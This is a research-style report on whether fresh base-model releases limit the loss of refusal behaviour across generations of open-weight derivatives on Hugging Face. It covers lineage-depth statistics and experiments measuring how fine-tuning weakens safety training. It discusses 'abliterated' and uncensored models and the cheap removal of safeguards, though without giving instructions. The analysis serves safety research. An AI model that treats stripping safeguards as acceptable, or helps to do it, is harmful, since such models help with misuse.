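# Whether new base-model releases reset safety drift in open-weight model populations

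## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family are well-known examples. Most people who publish such a model made it by modifying somebody else's weights, and others may modify theirs in turn. Laboratories usually train their models to refuse harmful requests before publishing them, but later changes often weaken that training, even unintentionally. The dispute is over whether this weakening builds up as models descend from other models, or stays limited because developers keep starting again from a laboratory's newest model.

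### Releases and derivatives

Laboratories make a language model in two main stages. General training on a very large body of text produces a pretrained model, which continues text fluently but has little tendency to refuse anything. Further training turns it into an instruct model, which follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Many laboratories publish both, and the two can differ widely in safety. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) ran the same tests on both versions of Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B. The pretrained model scored about 17 points lower than the instruct model on harmful misuse and about 35 points lower on requests for help with cyberattacks.

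A release is a model that others build on, published by the organisation responsible for training it (the releaser). Safeguards are the trained behaviours, mainly refusal of harmful requests, that limit what a model will help with. External filters do not count as safeguards here, because anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave them out.

A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. Under the working definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a model that shares only another's architecture or code is not derived from it. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) sort derivatives into four kinds in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. A fine-tune updates the parent's weights by continuing the training on new data. An adapter leaves the parent's weights frozen and adds a small trainable module, which takes far less compute to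 train. A merge combines the weights of several models arithmetically, with no further training. A compressed, or "quantized", copy stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that it needs less memory and runs faster. Compression is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, whereas fine-tunes and adapters are made to change it, so most of the worry about safeguards is about those two.

Wei and colleagues give an everyday example of how a model spreads. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with roughly seven billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which it made by training Qwen2.5-7B further. A hobbyist under the account name bartowski then compressed the instruct model into GGUF, a file format suited to ordinary computers, and uploaded the copy. Anyone with a decent laptop can now run it, or fine-tune and upload their own version.

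Depth is the number of derivation steps between a model and the release at the root of its family tree. The GGUF copy has depth two, counting from the pretrained model. But Alibaba took the first step itself, and that step added the safeguards. For any model descended from the laboratory's own instruct model, depth is therefore one more than the number of steps that could have removed safeguards.

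### How a hub records parentage

Nearly everything known about these family trees comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Each model there can have a card, a text file with a block of metadata at the top. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, an uploader can fill in the `base_model` field with the parent's identifier, or a list of parents for a merge. The site infers which of the four relations applies unless the uploader declares it. This produces a searchable tag, which for a fine-tune begins with `base_model:finetune:` and ends with the parent's name. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, followed such tags across 1.86 million models to reconstruct the trees.

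The field's name causes confusion because machine-learning researchers often use "base model" to mean a pretrained model, while on the hub the field holds a model's immediate parent, whatever kind of model that is. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Add base_model*, a user asked for a separate label for the original model. A Hugging Face developer answered that they had settled on `base_model` for fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies alike, which produces a tree that users can trace back one parent at a time.

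Parentage in these records depends largely on what uploaders disclose, and Wei and colleagues recovered a valid parent link for only about 750,000 of 2.56 million models. Some of the rest are original models, but an unknown number are probably derivatives whose makers left the parent field blank.

The other weakness is that the records often omit links between related base models. Wei and colleagues point out that Qwen3 is not linked to Qwen2, though it plainly continues that model, and Laufer and colleagues had to treat two sizes of Qwen1.5 as unrelated families. Uploaders can fill in a `new_version` field, but this only adds a link to the newer model on the older one's page. A new release therefore typically enters the records as a root, meaning a model with no ancestors, and this bookkeeping convention makes it look like a fresh start whether or not it is one.

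### Two pictures of descent

Take a family tree of ten models: one release and nine derivatives.

In the first picture, two developers start from the release. Others then build on each of their models in turn, until one line is five derivatives long and the other is four. Only two of the nine derivatives come straight from the release, so the direct-start share, written *m*, is 2/9. Now suppose that every step destroys a tenth of the remaining safeguards, so the loss per generation, written δ, is 0.1. The model at the end of the longer line then retains 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the release's safeguards. This can happen without anyone intending it, and such unintended loss is called safety drift.

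In the second picture, all nine developers start from the release. The tree is star-shaped, meaning that nearly all derivatives are direct children of the root. Here *m* is 1, and every derivative retains 90%. Some months later, the same laboratory or a rival publishes a better model, and the next nine developers start from that, forming a second star. A refresh is the arrival of a new release that developers adopt as their starting point in place of older ones. If refreshes are frequent enough and trees are flat enough, losses never accumulate beyond the first generation.

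The numbers in the drawing are invented, but it helps show where the disagreement lies. The shape of the tree does not settle it. If δ is close to zero, a line of forty derivatives does no harm. If one step can remove most of the safeguards, a perfect star offers no protection, because every child is already one step from the base model. A star also does not imply a refresh, since developers could keep building children directly on a release that is years old.

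δ is also only an average over very different cases. Among the derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested was a fine-tune, Vikhr-Instruct, that scored about 6 points *better* on safety than Meta's instruct model. At the other extreme lies deliberate removal, where somebody modifies a model in order to strip its safeguards and publishes what users call an uncensored model. That is not drift, and it does not need a long line of descent.

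### Who argues for what

Toh and Jain (2026) state the first picture most clearly in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, where they urge regulators to keep the most capable models from open download. They argue that a safety evaluation covers one set of weights and tells us little about the models others make from it. In their view, the models people run drift away from the one the laboratory evaluated, and "the drift widens with each generation of derivatives". The claim that derivatives can drift from the evaluated model has good support, since Toh and Jain cite several experiments in which a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars were enough to undo safety training. But they don't show that the drift widens with each generation, because those experiments measure the effect of one modification and none of their evidence covers a second or third generation.

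Other safety researchers largely assume that the supply chain is long. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that open-weight models often result from "many stages of modification and redistribution", which gives more people a chance to introduce harmful behaviour and makes it harder to say who is responsible. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares this supply chain to software registries such as npm, where a flaw in one package reaches programs whose developers have never heard of it. On this account, fine-tuning chains spread risk in the same way, but with worse record-keeping. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because flawed code passes down intact, while further training can deepen or reverse a partial loss of refusal.

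*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) is a more theoretical study of what happens to safety when systems change repeatedly. It uses "safety-property erosion" for cases where successive updates weaken a constraint that used to hold, even as the system gets better at its tasks, and "risk inheritance" for cases where an unsafe tendency survives into descendants. The paper is about AI that takes part in improving itself, rather than models modified by hobbyists on a hub, and it treats whether protections survive long sequences of varied updates as an open question.

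They also caution that similar failures in several descendants do not prove that anything was passed down. Two grandchildren of one release may both answer dangerous questions because their common parent had lost its safeguards, or because two developers independently trained on similar data. We can tell which happened only by testing the models in between.

Other arguments on this side draw on biology. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies population genetics to lines of models and finds that capabilities lost in a single-parent line stay lost, though the paper studies knowledge, not safeguards. The blogger bturtel, in *Darwin's LLMs*, argues that selection among copied and modified models operates regardless of what a few powerful organisations decide. If users prefer models that refuse less, the models they copy will refuse less, even if their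 family trees are shallow.

The second picture comes from research on the hub itself. Laufer and colleagues report that many family trees are "broadcast in nature", meaning that one model has many direct children, though a few lines run to nearly 40 generations. They tracked licences, languages, tasks and documentation, but not safeguards. They also found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other, on average, more than either resembles the parent, a result that deserves more attention in this dispute than it has had. It means that siblings tend to change in the same direction. If refusal behaves like the traits they measured, a new release would restore safeguards, but most of its fine-tunes would soon lose the same ones again.

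The idea of constant movement comes from *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025), which describes "nomadic" communities whose members crowd around each new model and leave after a few weeks. The paper counts comments and proposed edits on model pages, which are an indirect measure of the number of derivatives and an even less direct measure of safety.

Wei and colleagues found that later work mostly builds on a model's parent rather than on the model itself, as one would expect if trees are shallow. But they interpret this as path dependence around a small set of backbone models, including BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). Trees can apparently be shallow even when developers keep building on old models.

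Nobody appears to have combined these pieces into a single argument that new releases reset safety drift. Researchers who worry about lost safeguards rarely measure model family trees, and those who map the trees have not tested refusal across them. This report assembles the dispute from literatures that hardly cite one another, and the people it places on opposite sides have mostly not been responding to each other.

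### Three meanings of "reset"

"Reset" can mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, new derivatives start from the releaser's level of safety. This is true almost by definition for anyone who fine-tunes a new instruct model, since the refusal training comes with the weights. But a developer who starts from the pretrained version gets little refusal training, and the releaser's level of safety may be easy to lower. Thinking Machines, the company behind the Inkling models, concedes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" once the weights are public. It tested its own models by fine-tuning versions to comply with harmful requests and then measuring what those versions could do.

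A stronger claim is that the population average returns to the releaser's level, or close to it, since even a first-generation derivative may have lost some safeguards. Whether this happens depends on how many older models there are. Suppose a hub holds 900 older derivatives that retain 60% of their safeguards on average, and a new release brings 100 more that retain 90%. Although every new derivative starts from the new release, the average rises only from 60% to 63%. Counting each uploaded model once could also give a very different average from weighting each by its use, because a handful of models account for most downloads.

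The third meaning is that old unsafe models fall out of use. The releaser has very little power over this. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When users found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because copies already on people's machines stay there. An old model falls out of use only if the people running it decide to switch, and someone who chose an uncensored model for what it will do has no particular reason to.

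Any of these can hold without the other two. In the arithmetic above, new derivatives start well, but the average barely moves and the old models stay in use. The average could also recover without a new release. Han and Takahashi built a small add-on from the original instruct model and attached it to existing fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B; safety scores rose by about 8.5 points on average, against an average loss of 4.9. If developers patched most old derivatives this way, the average would return to the releaser's level even if a minority of users kept using the unpatched ones. Old unsafe models could also drop out of use entirely with no gain in safety, if their users moved to an uncensored version of the latest release.

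## How deep the recorded family trees of open models are

Much of the evidence on depth comes from the family trees that Laufer and colleagues reconstructed in August 2025 from the parent tags on Hugging Face.

The recorded family tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, spanned five generations and included 146 descendants. Eighteen were direct children: five fine-tunes and thirteen compressed copies. Sixteen of these had no children of their own. The other 128 models all descended from the remaining two, both fine-tunes, one of which had far more descendants than the other.

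Only 12% of Granite's derivatives came directly from the root, so its family tree is not a star, with every model attached to the root. The paper does not name the child model that has so many derivatives of its own, but IBM's instruct version is an obvious candidate. If so, most of the apparent depth comes from a step IBM took itself, before any outside developer modified the model. The same ambiguity affects almost every depth figure in the literature.

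### Broadcasts and long chains

To compare families of different sizes, Laufer and colleagues use structural virality, a measure that other researchers devised for posts spreading through social networks. *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?* (2020) defines it as the average distance between all pairs of nodes in a tree, counted in links along the shortest path. In a star, each child is one link from the root and two from every other child, so the average stays just under 2 however large the star grows. In a chain, the average rises with length. Of the two ten-model families in the previous section, the star scores 1.8 and the family with two long lines scores 3.7. Real cascades vary more widely. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) reports that one news item on the Chinese network Weibo scored about 2 with 630 nodes, while another scored 7.1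 with only 102.

Many model families have low structural virality, which is why Laufer and colleagues call them broadcasts. Low structural virality is weaker evidence of a shallow tree than it seems, because the measure ignores where the root is. Suppose a laboratory publishes a pretrained model and makes one instruct model from it, which a thousand developers then fine-tune. The family's structural virality is about 2, roughly the same as if the developers had all fine-tuned the pretrained model directly, but their models are at depth two instead of one.

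The same analysis found some models nearly 40 generations deep. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) mapped the hub as of June 2025 and listed the deepest lines by name. The longest ends in command-r-1-layer, which has 39 fine-tunes above it and whose name suggests a copy of Cohere's Command R cut down to a single layer. The next longest lines have about 20 steps. One of them runs from clinical_180K to clinical_260k, names that suggest one developer repeatedly saving the same model during training.

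*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) uses "snake" for a series of saved checkpoints, each the parent of the next, and "fan" for one parent with many children that differ only in their training settings. If the longest lines are mostly snakes, twenty recorded generations may come from a single fine-tuning job rather than from twenty unrelated people each modifying the previous person's model.

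Popular families also have long lines of descent. Rahman and colleagues count 25 levels below Llama-3.1-8B, 34 below Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 8 below Qwen2.5-1.5B. But a tree's maximum depth is little guide to the shape of the rest of it. *Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023) makes this point about retweets, where a cascade that spread from person to person can have the same maximum depth as a large broadcast with one long branch. Llama-3.1-8B has 7,544 recorded descendants, and a single chain of about 25 of them could account for all 25 levels.

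### How many fine-tunes sit at each depth

To compare different kinds of relatives, Laufer and colleagues counted how often each small family shape occurs among fine-tuning links, leaving out merges, adapters and compressed copies. They found 191,072 parent–child pairs, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. They do not publish a depth distribution, but one can be derived from these counts.

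The rest of the calculation is this report's own. In a tree, every model below the root has exactly one parent, so each fine-tune is the youngest member of exactly one parent–child pair. If it has a grandparent in the tree, it is also the youngest member of exactly one three-model chain, and if it has a great-grandparent, of exactly one four-model chain. The counts of pairs and chains therefore show that 191,072 fine-tunes are at depth one or more, 40,922 at depth two or more, and 10,965 at depth three or more. Subtraction gives 150,150 fine-tunes at depth one (78.6%), 29,957 at depth two (15.7%) and 10,965 at depth three or more (5.7%).

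The spectacular chains hardly register here. A line of 39 successive fine-tunes adds only 37 models to the deepest group.

Laufer and colleagues also found 119,795,843 pairs of siblings, or models that share a parent. Each pair gives two models one sibling each, so the average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings. A few parents with enormous numbers of children raise that average, and a typical fine-tune may have far fewer siblings. The same calculation for fine-tunes at depth two or more gives an average of about 580. So even the deeper models cluster around a few heavily used parents, as they would if many of those parents were official instruct models.

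The method could hide some depth. It counts a fine-tune of a merged model or a compressed copy as depth one, because neither has a fine-tuning link above it. The counts also pool several years of uploads, so they describe the stock of fine-tunes rather than what developers were doing in any given month.

### Why siblings resemble each other

Laufer and colleagues counted these shapes to compare relatives, and found that siblings are more alike than parent and child on all six similarity measures. Random changes would make parent and child more alike than siblings. Suppose a parent lists ten languages, a restrictive licence and a long, hand-written model card. If each child changed a few of these at random, it would differ from its parent by one set of changes and from a sibling by two.

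Child models tend to drop other languages and keep English, and to replace restrictive licences with permissive ones. Their model cards are about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Software probably causes some of these changes, since a popular training library fills in the card and tags the same way for every user.

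All of these traits are text on a web page, so we cannot tell from the result whether two fine-tunes of the same parent lose the same refusals. The result makes the idea worth testing, though a template is much simpler to inherit than a weakness.

### Language models have deeper trees

The 78.6% figure covers all sorts of fine-tunes, including image classifiers and speech recognisers. Language models matter most for safeguards, and their family trees tend to be deeper. Horwitz and colleagues measured depth across more than 314,000 models. Over 96% of the computer vision models were one step from the root, compared with only 55% of the language models, and more than 5% of the language models were at least five steps down. They conclude that language developers favour "iterative refinement over moving to the latest foundation models".

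This is the most direct challenge to the idea of a refresh in any family-tree study, but it does not quite follow from the data. Developers could move to each new release as it appears and still refine one another's work on it for a few rounds, which would produce deep but short-lived trees.

Much of the gap between 55% and 78.6% probably comes from what each count includes. Horwitz and colleagues follow every kind of link, and compressed copies are very common among language models. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team published the reasoning model QwQ-32B on 5 March 2025. A copy of the hub's records on Hugging Face, made six days later, lists QwQ-32B as a fine-tune of the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, and lists compressed copies of QwQ-32B from the Qwen team itself, bartowski, the LM Studio community and Unsloth. These copies have depth two, although nobody outside Alibaba had trained any of them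 further. Horwitz and colleagues found that 99.41% of compressed copies have no children, so these copies add a layer at the bottom of the tree without lengthening the chains of models that developers train further.

A smaller and newer sample falls in between. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses 455 of the most downloaded language models with under three billion parameters, and reports 383 derivation chains of length one, 118 of length two and 13 of length three. If these counts include shorter chains nested within longer ones, as Laufer and colleagues' do (the paper does not state this), then 69% of the derivatives are at depth one, 27% at depth two and 3% at depth three.

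| Source | Models counted | Depth one | Deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Fine-tunes of all kinds, fine-tuning links only | 78.6% (calculated above) | 15.7% at two, 5.7% at three or more |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Computer vision models, all links | over 96% | under 4% |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Language models, all links | 55% | over 5% at five or more |
| *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* | Popular language models under 3 billion parameters | 69% (if chains nest) | 27% at two, 3% at three |

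Rahman and colleagues also ran their method on Kaggle, a data science site, and found 1,696 links from one fine-tuned model to another and 467 from a base model to a fine-tuned one. Nearly four fifths of these links start from a model that was already fine-tuned, almost the reverse of the pattern on Hugging Face. The Kaggle graph is weak evidence because it has only 2,640 models and 59 base models, but it is a reason not to assume that open models always have shallow family trees.

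### Steps that the releaser took

For safeguards, the useful number is how many times somebody has modified a model since its last official safety training. The records do not include this number, and releasers fill in the parent field inconsistently. Meta and Microsoft each fine-tuned a base model to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-4-mini-instruct, but Meta lists Llama-3.1-8B as the parent and Microsoft lists none. A fine-tune of Meta's instruct model is therefore recorded at depth two, while a fine-tune of Microsoft's is recorded at depth one.

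This puts rough limits on the direct-start share, *m*, for fine-tunes. If none of the intermediate models were official releases, *m* would be 0.79. If every fine-tune at depth two had an official instruct model as its parent, *m* would be about 0.94. It could be slightly higher, because developers sometimes fine-tune their own instruct models further. The Qwen team, for example, lists QwQ-32B-Preview as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Deeper fine-tunes cluster around a few parents, which suggests that the true figure is well above 0.79, but nobody seems to have checked which parents are official.

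Derivatives can be unsafe even when *m* is high. The March 2025 records include a version of QwQ-32B, uploaded two days after the original, with the tags "abliterated" and "uncensored". Its maker had removed its tendency to refuse requests, but the hub lists it as an ordinary fine-tune, one step from an official release. In a tree diagram, it looks the same as a model fine-tuned on medical notes.

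### Merges have more than one line of descent

Everything above assumes that a model has one parent. A merge has at least two, so its depth can depend on which parent is counted. If a developer merges an official instruct model with a model five steps below it, the merge is one step from the release through the first parent and six through the second. Neither number is a good guide to the merge's safeguards, because the merge blends the weights of a model that has kept them all with those of a model that may have lost some.

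Researchers handle models with several parents in different ways. Laufer and colleagues leave merges out of the fine-tuning trees, and when they measure maximum depth and structural virality, they keep only the first listed parent, although the order of the list may mean nothing. Horwitz and colleagues use a directed acyclic graph instead of a tree. Its links have a direction and never loop back, and a model can have several parents.

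Wei and colleagues counted 14,455 merges in February 2026, only about 2% of the models in their network. Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times as common among language models as in computer vision, and merged language models often become more popular than their parents. Merges are also common in some of the deepest families. Of the 3,118 recorded descendants of Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose family has 34 levels, 1,305 are merges. Some of that depth may come from people merging models that were already merges.

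The "merge" label is unreliable. Wei and colleagues' example network shows NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B as a merge of several models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an image encoder from Google. Nobody can average the weights of two such different networks. More likely, NVIDIA joined them as separate parts of one system, and the hub labeled the result a merge because it listed several parents.

### Parents that nobody recorded

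Most models on the hub have no recorded parent. Rahman and colleagues report that about 550,000 of the 1.8 million models there in June 2025 had no metadata beyond a name, and nearly 400,000 more were empty.

Even when a model's parent is recorded, the parent may no longer be available. Of 33,870 models that Horwitz and colleagues identified as sources for others, 1,612 were no longer on the hub. One was a widely used copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose removal left 3,038 derivatives with a missing parent. The researchers restored it by hand. Rahman and colleagues saw about 780 models a day disappear over three weeks in mid-2025.

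Missing parent records make family trees look shallower than they are. If a fine-tune in the middle of a chain omits its parent, it appears as a root, and its descendants appear to be fewer generations deep. In one prominent example, DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on a Qwen model, but the March 2025 records list no parent, so its many derivatives appear to start from a fresh root. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, found the same problem on a larger scale in Laufer and colleagues' dataset. About 60% of models that handle both images and text appear there as roots, although many such models reuse an existing language model.

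The true share of deep models could be higher or lower than the recorded share, and because most parents are unknown, the difference could be large. An undocumented model with no children is left out of the count entirely. If most of these models are quick experiments on a popular release, including them would lower the share of deep models. A careless hobbyist fine-tuning Llama for the first time seems at least as likely to leave the parent field blank as someone working on the fifth generation of a merge.

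Even if every uploader filled in every field, the records would not show some kinds of dependence. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced the documented inputs to Olmo 3 Instruct, an official release, and found 409 upstream models and datasets in chains up to eight deep. Many of these supplied or filtered training data but passed on no weights, so they do not count towards depth here.

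### Recovering parentage from the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so researchers can reconstruct family trees from the weights without relying on documentation. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, showed that the distance between two models' weights correlates with the number of links between them in the tree. Their method, MoTHer, uses these distances to decide which models to connect and a statistic of the weight distribution to decide which model in each pair is the parent. It then finds the tree with the smallest total distance.

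MoTHer did poorly on real models from the hub. When Horwitz and colleagues tested it for the Model Atlas, it found the right parent for 33% of models in a Qwen family, 19% in a Llama family and 51% in a Stable Diffusion family. Their own method reached 79%, 80% and 85%. Most of the improvement came from simple rules about how people use the hub. Parents are older than their children in 99.73% of documented pairs, so the method uses upload dates to decide which model is the parent. Compressed copies and exact duplicates almost never have children, so the method assigns them none. If the models with the most similar weights were also uploaded at around the same time, the method assumes they form a chain, or "snake", and links each to the one before. Otherwise it assumes a "fan" and links them to the oldest.

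These scores come from families that the researchers thinned to keep the downloads manageable. For each parent, they kept at most three children that had no children of their own, which removes most of the models in any star-shaped family, where one parent has many such children. Accuracy could be quite different on a complete family with thousands of near-identical siblings.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, check a claimed relationship by comparing a model with its supposed parent, more distant ancestors and unrelated models. For language models, they used sibling pairs in place of grandparent-grandchild pairs, on the grounds that two rounds of fine-tuning separate the models in both kinds of pair. That is a reasonable shortcut for testing a detector, but it does not show how well the method tells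 a grandchild from a sibling, which anyone measuring the depth of a family tree needs to know.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE-Edge, a method that infers family trees without using model weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and the model's children inherit much of that increase. Suppose a developer trains a model on maths problems, and then trains a copy of it to translate. The copy is better than its parent at translation, and better than its grandparent at both translation and maths. Compared with a sibling that learned to summarise, it is better at translation and worse at summaries. TRACE-Edge scores each possible parent by taking the largest improvement and subtracting either the second-largest improvement or the largest decline, whichever is bigger,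 so only a true parent should score highly. The software then picks the tree with the highest total score.

On 25 small trees that the team built itself, TRACE-Edge identified the right parent 74% of the time with the original training examples and 56% with only similar ones. Guessing that every model was a direct child of the root scored 32%. TRACE-Edge placed models at the right depth 71% of the time with the original examples and 62% with similar ones. Accuracy drops without the original examples because the traces of earlier ancestors' training, which reveal depth, are then hard to detect. Outsiders rarely have the training data for an undocumented model, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for most of the hub. The tests excluded merges and assumed that no model in the tree was missing.

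For open-weight models, the weights are usually available to compare. In the same 25 trees, comparing weights recovered every link, but not which model in each pair came from the other. Results on messier collections are weaker. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared 18 image generators, including five merges, and found that the distance between their "fingerprints" matched their distance in the family tree only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.46.

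None of these studies gives a depth distribution for the hub with the missing links restored, so it is still unclear whether recovered links deepen the trees. The closest evidence comes from Horwitz and colleagues, who manually inspected the 800 largest families in their data and filled in missing parents, which joined some large families together. Placing one family under another increases the depth of the lower family's models, which may partly explain why their language trees are deeper than Laufer and colleagues' figures suggest. An automatic reconstruction would also need careful interpretation, because rules that treat compressed copies as having no descendants and attach fans to the oldest model partly determine the resulting shape.

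### Newer counts, and what people download

The most recent large count, by Wei and colleagues, is from February 2026. They don't report depth, but they found that only 29,286 models had both a parent and a child. Their network contains roughly 620,000 derivatives, so about 95% of them have no recorded children.

They also gave each of those 29,286 models a score based on what other developers did in the 90 days after its release. A score of 1 means that everyone built on the new model and nobody on its parent, and −1 means the opposite. The average was −0.53, with most models close to −1. This shows that a single derivative is seldom built on as much as its parent, but not how many models descend from all derivatives combined, so it isn't strong evidence that the trees are flat. For example, if a release gains 300 new children in 90 days and each of them has five children of its own, each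 of the 300 scores about −0.97, even though five sixths of the derivatives in the family are grandchildren.

All of these figures count an abandoned experiment the same as a model with millions of users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses Hugging Face's internal download logs, counting each user at most once a day per model. The 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of the total, and a million others made up the rest. Many of these downloads came from accounts that repackage other people's models. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, the LM Studio community account, which publishes compressed copies, had the largest share of downloads of any developer, at 16.4%.

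## How much safety fine-tuning removes, and whether repeated rounds add up

Most recorded fine-tunes are one step from the root of their family tree, but a sizeable minority are deeper. How much that minority matters depends on how much each step weakens the safeguards. If the first fine-tune does nearly all the damage, a model five steps down is hardly less safe than a model one step down, but if every step removes a similar share, long lines of descent are a real danger. Few experiments have tested this directly. In the best of them, the first round removed the most safety, while later rounds removed less and sometimes restored some of what was lost. Another study found a steady decline.

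### Why harmless data can weaken refusal

The training data usually has nothing to do with safety. A developer fine-tunes a model on maths problems or legal questions, with no harmful examples, and the fine-tuned model answers requests that the original would have refused. Researchers have offered several explanations, and more than one could be true.

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that safety training mostly alters the first few words of a reply. The model then continues as it began, refusing after "I can't help" and helping after "Here is". The knowledge needed to answer remains in the weights. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples that answer directly could shift those opening words back, for harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

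Another explanation is forgetting. Neural networks that learn a new task tend to get worse at earlier ones, because training changes the same weights without preserving what they did before. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats refusal as one of those earlier tasks. In its experiments, models kept refusing if they saw a small set of old safety examples during fine-tuning, a standard remedy for forgetting. This fits the forgetting explanation but doesn't prove it, since practising refusal would help whatever caused the loss.

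Guo and colleagues also cite Ji and colleagues, who found that further fine-tuning pulls models back towards their pretrained behaviour, more strongly in larger models. On this view, safety training only shallowly changes behaviour that a model learned from vastly more text.

These explanations lead to different predictions for models that are fine-tuned many times in succession. If refusal depends mainly on the opening words of a response, one round of fine-tuning may remove most of the safety behaviour that can be lost. If models return towards their pretrained behaviour, the loss should slow as they get close to it. If the cause is forgetting, the loss could continue with each new task, although training on a related task might restore some of the old behaviour.

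### What one round costs in the laboratory

Alssum and colleagues did their own safety training on the pretrained Llama-2-7B, using 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned separate copies on one task each and tested every copy on harmful requests from three standard collections. They used Llama Guard, a Meta model, to classify the replies as safe or unsafe.

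The copy trained on school maths gave harmful answers 66.0% of the time. The rate was 46.4% for the copy trained on Python code, but only 6.2% for the one trained to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Replacing a tenth of the training examples with harmful ones raised the rates to 76.7% for maths, 86.9% for code and 78.3% for film reviews, so the choice of task mattered much less.

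Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found a far smaller effect in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, using the same maths problems and the same version of Llama Guard. They fine-tuned official instruct models and tested them on 1,840 harmful questions. The share of unsafe replies rose from 5.1% to 6.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. It fell from 27.0% to 8.5% for Qwen3-4B, so maths training apparently made that model safer.

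The two studies used different generations of models and different harmful questions, but the biggest difference is probably the original safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* used 10,000 examples, which is much less safety training than a large laboratory gives its own instruct model. If that explains the gap between the results, the paper overstates how much safety fine-tuning removes from official releases.

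Official models can still lose a good deal of their safety in one round of fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which initially gave harmful answers to 5.8% of harmful requests. One round raised that rate to 10.4% when the training data was science questions, 28.7% when it was German news summaries and 30.4% when it was code.

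Safety also depends on how long fine-tuning lasts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested their models after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally got worse during the first pass or two and then improved, and by the end both of their 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. The researchers don't know why. Task accuracy was also highest at the end, so a developer who trains for the best task performance may publish a safer model than one who stops early to save money.

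### An audit of models that people published

Han and Takahashi tested derivatives that were already on Hugging Face. Using records from January 2026, they ranked language models of one to two billion parameters by number of derivatives and collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of the top four. A keyword search for fine-tuning and safety terms cut the list to 1,298. A language model then checked whether each model card described the task, method, training data and safety measures, and they picked a small, varied set by hand from the better-documented ones. For the main tests, they kept relatives of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B.

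This procedure leaves out the undocumented uploads that make up much of the hub and deliberately includes some models built to be unsafe. As the researchers acknowledge, the averages therefore do not estimate how much safety a typical derivative loses.

The researchers gave each model 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks covering four areas: harmful misuse, help with cyberattacks, needless refusal of harmless requests, and general ability. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better on every benchmark, so a model that gives harmful answers to 30% of the prompts in a misuse benchmark scores 70. The published scores use about 40% of the prompts, because the researchers needed the rest to build their safety add-on.

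The eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points below it on harmful misuse. The table also shows how much one set of weights in a middle layer changed relative to the instruct model.

| Relative of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Points lost on misuse | Change in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (pretrained) | 17.5 | 18.3% |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 14.2 | 18.3% |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 5.7 | 1.3% |
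| code-instruct | 3.1 | 18.3% |
| CyberXP_Agent | 2.0 | 3.8% |
| Abliterated | 1.9 | 3.4% |
| APIGen-FC | 1.1 | 0.9% |
| Vikhr-Instruct | −6.2 (safer) | 2.4% |

The first row should not count as a loss, because the pretrained model is the instruct model's parent. Excluding it lowers the average loss to 3.1 points. Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct probably don't belong in the average either. Their weights are exactly as far from the instruct model's as the pretrained model's are, while every other derivative is much closer. The most likely explanation is that their makers started from the pretrained model, in which case the two models never had Meta's safety training. Excluding all three lowers the average loss to 0.9 points.

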